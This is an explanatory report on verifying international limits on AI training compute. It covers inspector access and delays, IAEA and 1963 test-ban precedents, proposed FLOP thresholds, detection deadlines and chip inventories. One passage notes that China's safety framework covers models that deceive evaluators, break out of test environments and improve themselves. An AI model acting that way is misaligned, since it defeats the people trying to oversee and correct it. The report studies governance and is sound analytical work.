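# Verifying limits on AI computing power, and how access for inspectors is delayed during negotiations

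## What verification is, and which limits on computing power exist today

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement and using it to judge compliance. It depends on access, and a state can agree to inspections but still keep inspectors out. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, said that an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran gave his inspectors access to Iran. Iran had indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal was reached and sanctions ended, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

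A similar dispute could arise over artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed that governments limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Such a limit would bind rival governments only if each could check that the other was complying. No compute treaty exists as of December 2026, so practical experience with verification comes from weapons inspections and export controls. Anything specific to a compute treaty is still a proposal.

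### The parts of a verification regime

Suppose two governments agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Training is the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights, using large amounts of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it performs. The agreement achieves little on its own, because neither government knows what the other's data centres are doing.

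Each government would make a declaration listing the AI chips it holds and where they are. Monitoring covers the time between visits, using cameras, seals and activity logs to keep a continuous record. If the record has no gaps, inspectors do not need to recount everything (arms controllers call this continuity of knowledge). An inspection is a visit, usually to a declared site, but some treaties also let one party demand a short-notice visit to a place it only suspects, which is called a challenge inspection. Somebody must then judge whether the evidence shows compliance. If it does not, somebody must respond, perhaps by withholding relief. Relief is what the inspected state receives for complying, such as lifted sanctions, fuel or permission to buy chips.

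The parts of a verification system depend on each other. An inspector who counts 9,000 chips in a hall learns little unless the host has already declared a number. The parties also need to agree beforehand on who decides what a refused visit means, or a refusal will have no consequences. The IAEA has run a system like this for nuclear material for decades, combining accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. Its dispute with Iran shows that a host can still delay inspectors' entry.

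### Where the evidence comes from

A government can get evidence by three routes, which differ mainly in how much the other side has to agree to. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which it uses without the other side's permission. A very large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because it needs a big building, cooling equipment and a heavy power connection. But a satellite image of the roof does not show whether the data centre is training an AI model or streaming video, and a few racks of chips in an ordinary office block would not stand out.

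Verification can go much further when the host grants access. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building powerful AI under current conditions, describes the options in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Visiting inspectors could count chips, examine them for tampering, audit a site's security and install cameras. MIRI compares this with inspections under START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty, and thinks states could begin almost immediately with current technology. It would also draw on whistleblowers and interviews with staff. All of this requires the host's consent, which the host must give again for every visit and can be slow to give.

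The remaining method is a device built into the hardware. In one design, a chip responds to signals from several servers at known locations, and the delay of each reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to the other servers narrow the area. The host has to consent only once, when the chips are installed. Each chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key, but MIRI concedes that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. A government intent on cheating would be such an attacker, so for now these devices can supplement inspectors in a treaty between rivals but cannot replace them.

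### Why regulate compute, and why it may be the wrong thing

Chips are physical objects, unlike model weights and code, which anyone who has the files can copy. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, with fast links between them and a great deal of electricity, and the supply chain for these chips has few suppliers. MIRI therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, many of which never train an AI model.

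A count of chips also puts a ceiling on training, by simple arithmetic. The compute *C* of a run is

*C = N × R × U × t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, *U* the fraction of that speed that the chips reach in practice, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit of comparison (hence "H100-equivalent"), performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days, deliver about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who knows *N* can work out how long a forbidden run would take. The same formula puts a value on delay: a host that keeps inspectors out of that hall for 30 days has had time for a third of the run.

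Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, a threshold *T* fixed today will after *t* months permit a model that would have needed *T* × 2^(*t*/*h*) at the outset. For example, if the halving time were twelve months, a three-year-old threshold would permit a model that would have needed eight times the threshold when it was set. MIRI accepts that states would have to keep adjusting what counts as AI compute.

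If inspectors watch only very large data centres, a cheat has a reason to distribute one training run across many small ones, each of which looks harmless. The small centres still have to exchange a lot of data, and MIRI discusses limits on the bandwidth between chips as one countermeasure. It also lists progress in distributed training among the main unsolved difficulties.

Training is no longer the only source of AI capability. A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, attempt a problem many times or run as many copies at once. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, did better on hard problems when it used more compute for each answer. A limit on training runs does not cover this gain. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so inspectors need a way to test an operator's claim that its chips only serve customers. Chips that can only do inference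 would help, but designers would have to deliberately make them unable to train models. MIRI suspects that a determined state could use today's inference-oriented chips for training.

The chip supply chain may not stay narrow. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump defended the sale of older chips to China by pointing out that "China makes chips too". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy because they were building their own, though he described them as "probably many years behind". If China catches up sooner than he expects, records of American sales will cover a shrinking share of its chips.

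Regulating compute can still be useful despite these problems. Governments could lower the threshold over time, add up the compute used in runs at different sites, and count inference as well. But each change would require inspectors to see more of what a data centre does, so a refused or postponed visit would matter more.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The restrictions on compute now in force are export controls, which a government imposes on sales abroad without the target country's consent. The most recent American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, extends licensing requirements to advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such rules restrict China's supply without limiting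 American compute, and they give China no right to check anything in return.

In the United States, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. It covers model safety and the companies' internal controls but does not cap compute. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

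Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to report to the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The channel was still not working in mid-November,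 and officials were calling one another directly instead, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Before the meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU found no further details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese summary of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip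 row*).

This was a shift for Trump. In September he had said that both countries opposed guardrails and that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). His two November statements are compatible if he accepts a bargain between two governments but rejects any wider body, though he has not explicitly said so.

The most specific result was an agreement between the presidents, as reported by Bessent, that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The two governments left it out of every written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not settled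 which operations count as major. The agreement includes no declaration, monitoring or inspection, and it governs how armed forces use AI rather than how much compute anyone has. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The calls to pace development, and the case for and against an agreement

Some of the pressure for stronger limits in 2026 came from the industry. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He and other American executives argued that developers might have to slow work on the most capable models if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, described the mechanism in an interview with The Indian Express. Each laboratory would have an independent evaluator with employee-level access during training,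 and checkpoints would activate once a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Because the trigger is capability rather than FLOP, the scheme avoids the weaknesses of compute as a proxy. However, it requires far more intrusive access than counting chips does, and either government seems unlikely to grant that to the other. The calls grew sharper in November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by urging a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported.

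The United States and China have reason to reach an agreement because AI poses dangers that neither can remove alone. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document from a national standards committee, covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments and improve themselves. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and attacks by non-state groups as subjects for the talks. A government that restrains only its own developers still faces the same risks from the other country's developers, and also falls behind in AI development. A mutual limit that each side can check would remove that disadvantage. At the Shenzhen summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah. MIRI argues that inspectors could start with today's tools, but that tamper-proof chips and reliable ways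 to classify workloads need research now if they are to be ready when governments want them.

Opponents doubt both the aim and the means. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the US back against China, and Bessent told CNBC that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as AsiaOne reports. Beijing has grounds for suspicion too. Amodei pairs his pacing proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied on 14 September that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao, in The Indian Express, reads this as a response to the framing, not a position on any particular mechanism. Still, a cap at present levels would lock in China's disadvantage. The means are doubtful because training runs contain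 secrets that neither side wants to show, and the indirect methods that would protect those secrets are, as MIRI admits, hard to make robust against a party trying to cheat. Better verification could meet that technical objection, but not Bessent's, which applies even to a limit that both sides keep.

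## Deciding what must be detected, and how soon

No inspection system catches every violation, so two governments negotiating a compute limit would have to agree on how large a violation theirs must detect, how likely inspectors should be to find it, and how early the warning must come. If the standard is too strict, inspectors will need more access than a host will allow, but if it is too loose, a violator can finish a forbidden training run before anyone notices.

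### The standard for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors measure violations in "significant quantities". In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines one as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

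The IAEA decides how early it must detect a theft by estimating how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb. It puts this conversion time at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

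The IAEA based its timeliness goals, listed in the 2001 edition of the glossary, on these conversion times. Inspectors should detect the removal of a significant quantity within one month if the material is unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment or irradiation. The goals can be longer in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material. They do not fully match the conversion times, even for the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal could finish making weapon components in ten days, almost three weeks before the deadline for detecting the removal.

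Inspectors also choose a detection probability when they decide how many items to sample. The IAEA's "high" level is 90 per cent and its "low" level is 20 per cent. Even a 20 per cent chance is useful against a state that cheats repeatedly, because five independent checks would catch it about two times in three. The IAEA usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, since somebody has to investigate each one. At 5 per cent, a compute treaty that applied one such test every month at each of 200 data centres would produce about 120 false alarms a year between governments that already distrust each other.

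A state could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or in small amounts over a long period. The IAEA uses frequent checks to detect abrupt diversion and a full stocktake at the end of each accounting period to detect slow diversion. A compute treaty would face the same problem, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume the run months later.

### Three inspections or seven

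In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

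The number of inspections the United States asked for had been falling for months. Soviet officials believed that the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four in 1962. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By 6 February 1963 the official figure was ten, but William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told CIA director John McCone that he would accept six, according to McCone's notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. The Harvard Crimson reported soon afterwards that the United States had lowered its figure to seven.

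Foster had some technical grounds for flexibility. Seismology had improved, and he expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, perhaps half of which American intelligence could rule out. That would leave about 25. Suppose that one of them was a secret test, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that a visit to the right site always produced proof. Three inspections would then catch the test 12 per cent of the time and seven would catch it 28 per cent of the time. But if six of the 25 events were tests, three inspections would find at least one of them 58 per cent of the time and seven would do so about 90 per cent of the time. (These percentages are illustrative calculations from Foster's estimates, not figures that the negotiators used.)

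The case for seven inspections therefore depended on which violation mattered. Foster's staff thought the Soviets might get away with one test or a few, but not with a series long enough to be useful. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told President Kennedy on 18 February that six inspections, or eight to ten, would give a high enough probability of preventing a significant test. McCone disagreed because he thought the Soviets could spread a series over several locations without being caught and learn something valuable from it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*. Colonel Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, complained that the agency's statisticians had used an "acceptable probability" to play down the need for thorough detection. He thought the same statistics now made the whole proposed system look unsound.

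Moscow treated the number of visits as a measure of its exposure to espionage. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, and in July he withdrew his offer of even three. In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, but left underground tests legal.

### Who decides what is adequate

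Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification, has argued that what counts as adequate verification depends on political judgement as well as monitoring technology. As Daley summarises her work, political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and sometimes exploit genuine uncertainty for their own ends. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out and how much a state would lose if caught.

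The events of 1963 largely support Gallagher. American officials had access to similar estimates, but some wanted six inspections, some wanted ten, and others wanted a different treaty. Scientists did not claim the decision for themselves either. In 1961, Fisk forwarded an expert panel's report on the technical side of a test ban, which advised against letting technical issues control the policy (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*).

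However, the instruments limited what politicians could choose. Foster put the smallest explosion the system could detect at 1 kiloton in granite, 2 in limestone, and 10 to 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. A smaller test would not have appeared on the list of suspicious events, so no quota of inspections would have caught it. More sensitive instruments would have added earthquakes to the list, making each inspection less likely to find a test.

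Foster and McCone also disagreed about some facts. Experiments could in principle have shown whether a series of tests would escape detection, but Kennedy would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. A compute treaty would raise both kinds of question. Engineers can measure how often a monitoring system misses a hidden training run, but governments must decide what miss rate to accept.

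Daley wants the two sides to start testing monitoring systems together before their positions harden. They would try out agreed methods of cheating and publish the range of uncertainty in the results. An international Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. Joint tests would make it harder to present a remote possibility of cheating as a fatal flaw, but they would not remove the political conflict over access. A government that fears espionage shows inspectors less, its rival's domestic critics use the resulting doubt to demand a stricter standard, and the stricter standard requires more access.

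### Thresholds proposed for AI

Existing proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on how large a training run to forbid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that already existed when the treaty began, the ban would start lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

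In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four set numerical limits. Besides the MIRI draft, these were *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Two of them also limit the speed of a computing cluster, in FLOP per second.

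| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

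The licensing limits correspond to roughly 100 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 1,000 for Aguirre. Their bans correspond to 10,000 and 100,000.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set a low limit on training compute because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. A considerable drawback is that the treaty would ban new models of a size that companies had already built. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

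The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. A set of 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a set could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They expect the limit to be hard to enforce but would still consider lowering it to eight.

Higher thresholds are easier to verify because the violations are bigger. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, far above the smallest explosions Foster had expected to detect in 1963. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would similarly let inspectors concentrate on very large clusters, although Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a ban would miss a dangerous model that needs less compute.

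All these thresholds also become less useful if somebody has already trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control the use of chips to run models as well as to train them, which would require more invasive inspections.

### How long an inspector can wait

Rearranging the formula for training compute turns a threshold into a deadline for inspectors:

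*run time = T / (N × R × U)*

where *T* is the threshold and *N*, *R* and *U* are again the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. The table below gives illustrative calculations, not figures from the proposals. It assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
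| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

Scher and colleagues give a shorter time for 16 chips, two years, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. A treaty should probably use their assumptions, since a state that cheats will use its best engineers.

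Inspectors have to intervene before the run ends. Daley's point is that detecting a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The longest delay that a treaty can tolerate is therefore

*longest tolerable delay = run time − response time*

The delay starts at the last moment when inspectors knew the chips were doing nothing forbidden. Response time covers examining the evidence, agreeing on what it means and getting the run stopped. If this takes 14 days, the tolerable delay for 1,000 chips and a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is 15 days. If inspectors visit every ten days, stalling a visit for more than five days after it falls due would exceed that limit.

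With 10,000 chips and the same ban, the run would be over in three days, so a response that takes two weeks would come too late even if an inspector arrived immediately. Visits alone cannot enforce the limit at such a site. The parties would need continuous monitoring, and an automatic consequence if the monitoring stopped. Scher and colleagues would require the operator to switch the chips off whenever inspectors could not be sufficiently sure how they were being used.

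An access delay that seems short in nuclear diplomacy can be long enough to break a limit on compute. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspected site. In that time, 10,000 unobserved chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is eight times the limit in the MIRI draft and just below the threshold for a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the faster assumptions of Scher and colleagues, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed both limits. The delay would hardly affect a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, since the chips would complete at most 2 per cent of a forbidden run.

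Several short delays can be as harmful as one long one, because the developer can pause the run whenever inspectors return. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, whether the host gets them from 1,000 chips over 29 days or from several gaps at different sites. A treaty would therefore need to cap the total number of unobserved chip-days as well as the length of each delay, much as the IAEA does a periodic stocktake to catch slow diversion.

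These deadlines may be too strict, depending on how much time a low threshold leaves for diplomacy before a dangerous model can be built. Nobody knows how much time that is, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their legal limit below the level at which they expect danger, so breaking it is not the same as building a dangerous model, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is already about enough for a bomb. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach it, and a government that discovered the breach after a month would still have most of a year to act.

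The level also falls as developers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If the parties lower the threshold to keep pace, 1,000 chips that now take 29 days to reach it would take less than 10 days after one year and about 3 days after two. Response time does not shrink with the threshold, so with a 14-day response, the tolerable delay would reach zero after about eight months. The limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would have to fall to about five after a year and two after two years.

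Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten a 29-day run to four days with little warning. This is the main reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods, a measure they admit is controversial. If the restriction worked, detection deadlines would shrink more slowly.

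The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either government could therefore keep an outdated threshold in force by withholding approval.

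## Counting the chips and looking for those not declared

A compute treaty would need a baseline, meaning an agreed list of the chips each side holds when the treaty begins. Without one, inspectors could not tell whether any chips had disappeared. The host government would write the list, and inspectors would then check that it is correct, meaning that every chip on it exists and is in its listed location. They would also have the much harder task of checking that the list is complete, meaning that the government holds no other chips.

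The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each government 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, so that a government couldn't explain a missing chip by claiming it had been scrapped. If the register also listed each chip's owner, inspectors could compare it with manufacturers' sales records.

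### Checking the chips on the list

Inspectors do not have to find every serial number. Suppose a list has *N* chips, of which *d* are absent, and inspectors pick *n* entries at random and look for each one. An absent chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that all *d* of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If inspectors accept a chance *b* of missing them all, the number of checks they need is

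*n = N(1 − b^(1/d))*

For a list of 100,000 chips and a *b* of 5 per cent, inspectors need about 300 checks if 1,000 chips are absent, but about 26,000 if only 10 are. The number of checks depends more on the share of chips that are absent than on the length of the list. If 1 per cent are absent, about 300 checks are enough whether the list has 100,000 entries or a million. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA uses this formula for nuclear material as an approximation to an exact one. The approximation slightly overstates the number of checks needed, so inspectors check slightly more than they have to rather than too few.

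The IAEA sets *d* at the number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity. A compute treaty could use the number of chips that would finish a forbidden run before anyone could stop it. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach the threshold, so inspectors could set *d* at 10,000 or more and would need only about 30 checks. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, and finding 16 absent chips on the same list would take about 17,000 checks, or one chip in six.

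The formula also assumes that all items are alike. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) describes this as generally untrue to some extent. Chips differ a lot. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. About 435 missing TPUv7s therefore make up 1,000 H100-equivalents, and finding one of them takes almost 690 checks instead of 300. Inspectors would probably have to sample each type of chip separately.

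No matter how many entries inspectors check, their sample will never include a chip that the host left off the list. To test whether the list is complete, they need other evidence, preferably evidence that the host did not choose.

### Reconstructing an inventory: South Africa, 1991 to 1993

Iraq gave inspectors incomplete declarations, and North Korea's first declaration started a dispute that lasted for years. South Africa is the best example of what inspectors can establish when the host wants them to succeed.

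South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September. Four days later the IAEA's General Conference called for inspectors to verify that the country's nuclear inventory was complete (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995, *Nuclear verification in South Africa*). It did so because people had claimed for years that South Africa had a weapons programme.

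A team of senior IAEA inspectors began work in South Africa in November 1991. Over several months they compared the operating records of nuclear plants with the accounting records from the same period, and analysed the type and quantity of the material. Operating records indicate how much a plant should have produced, and accounting records list what its owner stored or shipped, so inspectors need an explanation for any output missing from the accounts. Von Baeckmann and colleagues stress how much this work depended on South African officials, who had to let inspectors into plants that had already closed and supply historical operating records.

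The inventory that South Africa submitted in 1991 did not mention its nuclear weapons programme, which the government had dismantled before signing the safeguards agreement, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only on 24 March 1993, sixteen months after inspections began. The IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its inspection team and had the team examine the former programme too. South Africa invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). Pabian, an American government analyst, also visited key facilities and interviewed the programme's principal scientists, according to his *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995).

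Some uncertainty remained because inspectors could examine only what was left of the programme. South Africa said that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and computer software (*South Africa*, 2023). Von Baeckmann and colleagues count seven devices, while Pabian counts six because South Africa never finished the seventh.

The uranium accounts could not be exact either. For example, if a plant has produced 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and inspectors can reconstruct its output to within 3 per cent, the uncertainty is 30 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA eventually reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete. This is weaker than saying the inventory was complete, but it was probably the strongest claim inspectors could honestly make.

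Chips would be easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they can be counted individually, while some nuclear material gets stuck in the pipes of enrichment plants. But nuclear material also leaves traces that inspectors can measure years later. An empty rack does not show which chips it once held, so inspectors looking for missing chips would depend even more on paperwork than nuclear inspectors do.

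### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three problems: preventing forbidden work at monitored sites, making sure that newly made chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on the first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to become unmanageable first as thresholds fall, because inspectors working on the other two problems at least know that the chips exist. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the treaty begins.

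Following new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Any factory where they could not do so would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could then keep a running balance:

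*unaccounted chips = chips made − chips declared − chips in transit or in stock − chips certified as destroyed*

For chips made before the treaty, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers and server assemblers, and let foreign inspectors check samples of them. Even a secret government project has probably bought chips from a traceable seller. The records are most convincing when the host doesn't control the seller. They are becoming less convincing in China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A foreign inspector would have to trust Huawei's production figures or get access to the factories.

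Public data on who owns AI chips have large gaps. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A cluster of a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days, although it would be extremely hard to hide.

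These "chips" are almost certainly units of computing capacity, not physical objects. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 20 million H100-equivalents from Epoch AI, which also measures ownership in that unit. Epoch AI's researchers estimate holdings from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories, so their database could not serve as a register of serial numbers. Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish where they are, and Epoch AI's separate catalogue of data centres covers sites holding only 15 per cent of the total.

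A count at this level of detail can easily be wrong by a million H100-equivalents. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about that amount, or 5 per cent. That error is as large as the residue Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be left with. There can also be a delay of months between a recorded sale and the chips starting work in a data centre, because chip makers record the sale when they deliver to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler.

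Epoch AI's more recent *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, whoever owns it. The estimate is useful because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, but it does not locate the chips with unknown owners.

The figure of 1.12 million leaves out chips smuggled to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates these separately, using two methods, in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The first method adds up alleged diversions, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central assumption is that a quarter of all diversion had come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and it gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the estimated number of Chinese resellers by their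 likely sales and gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both methods rely on some of the same news reports and indictments, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

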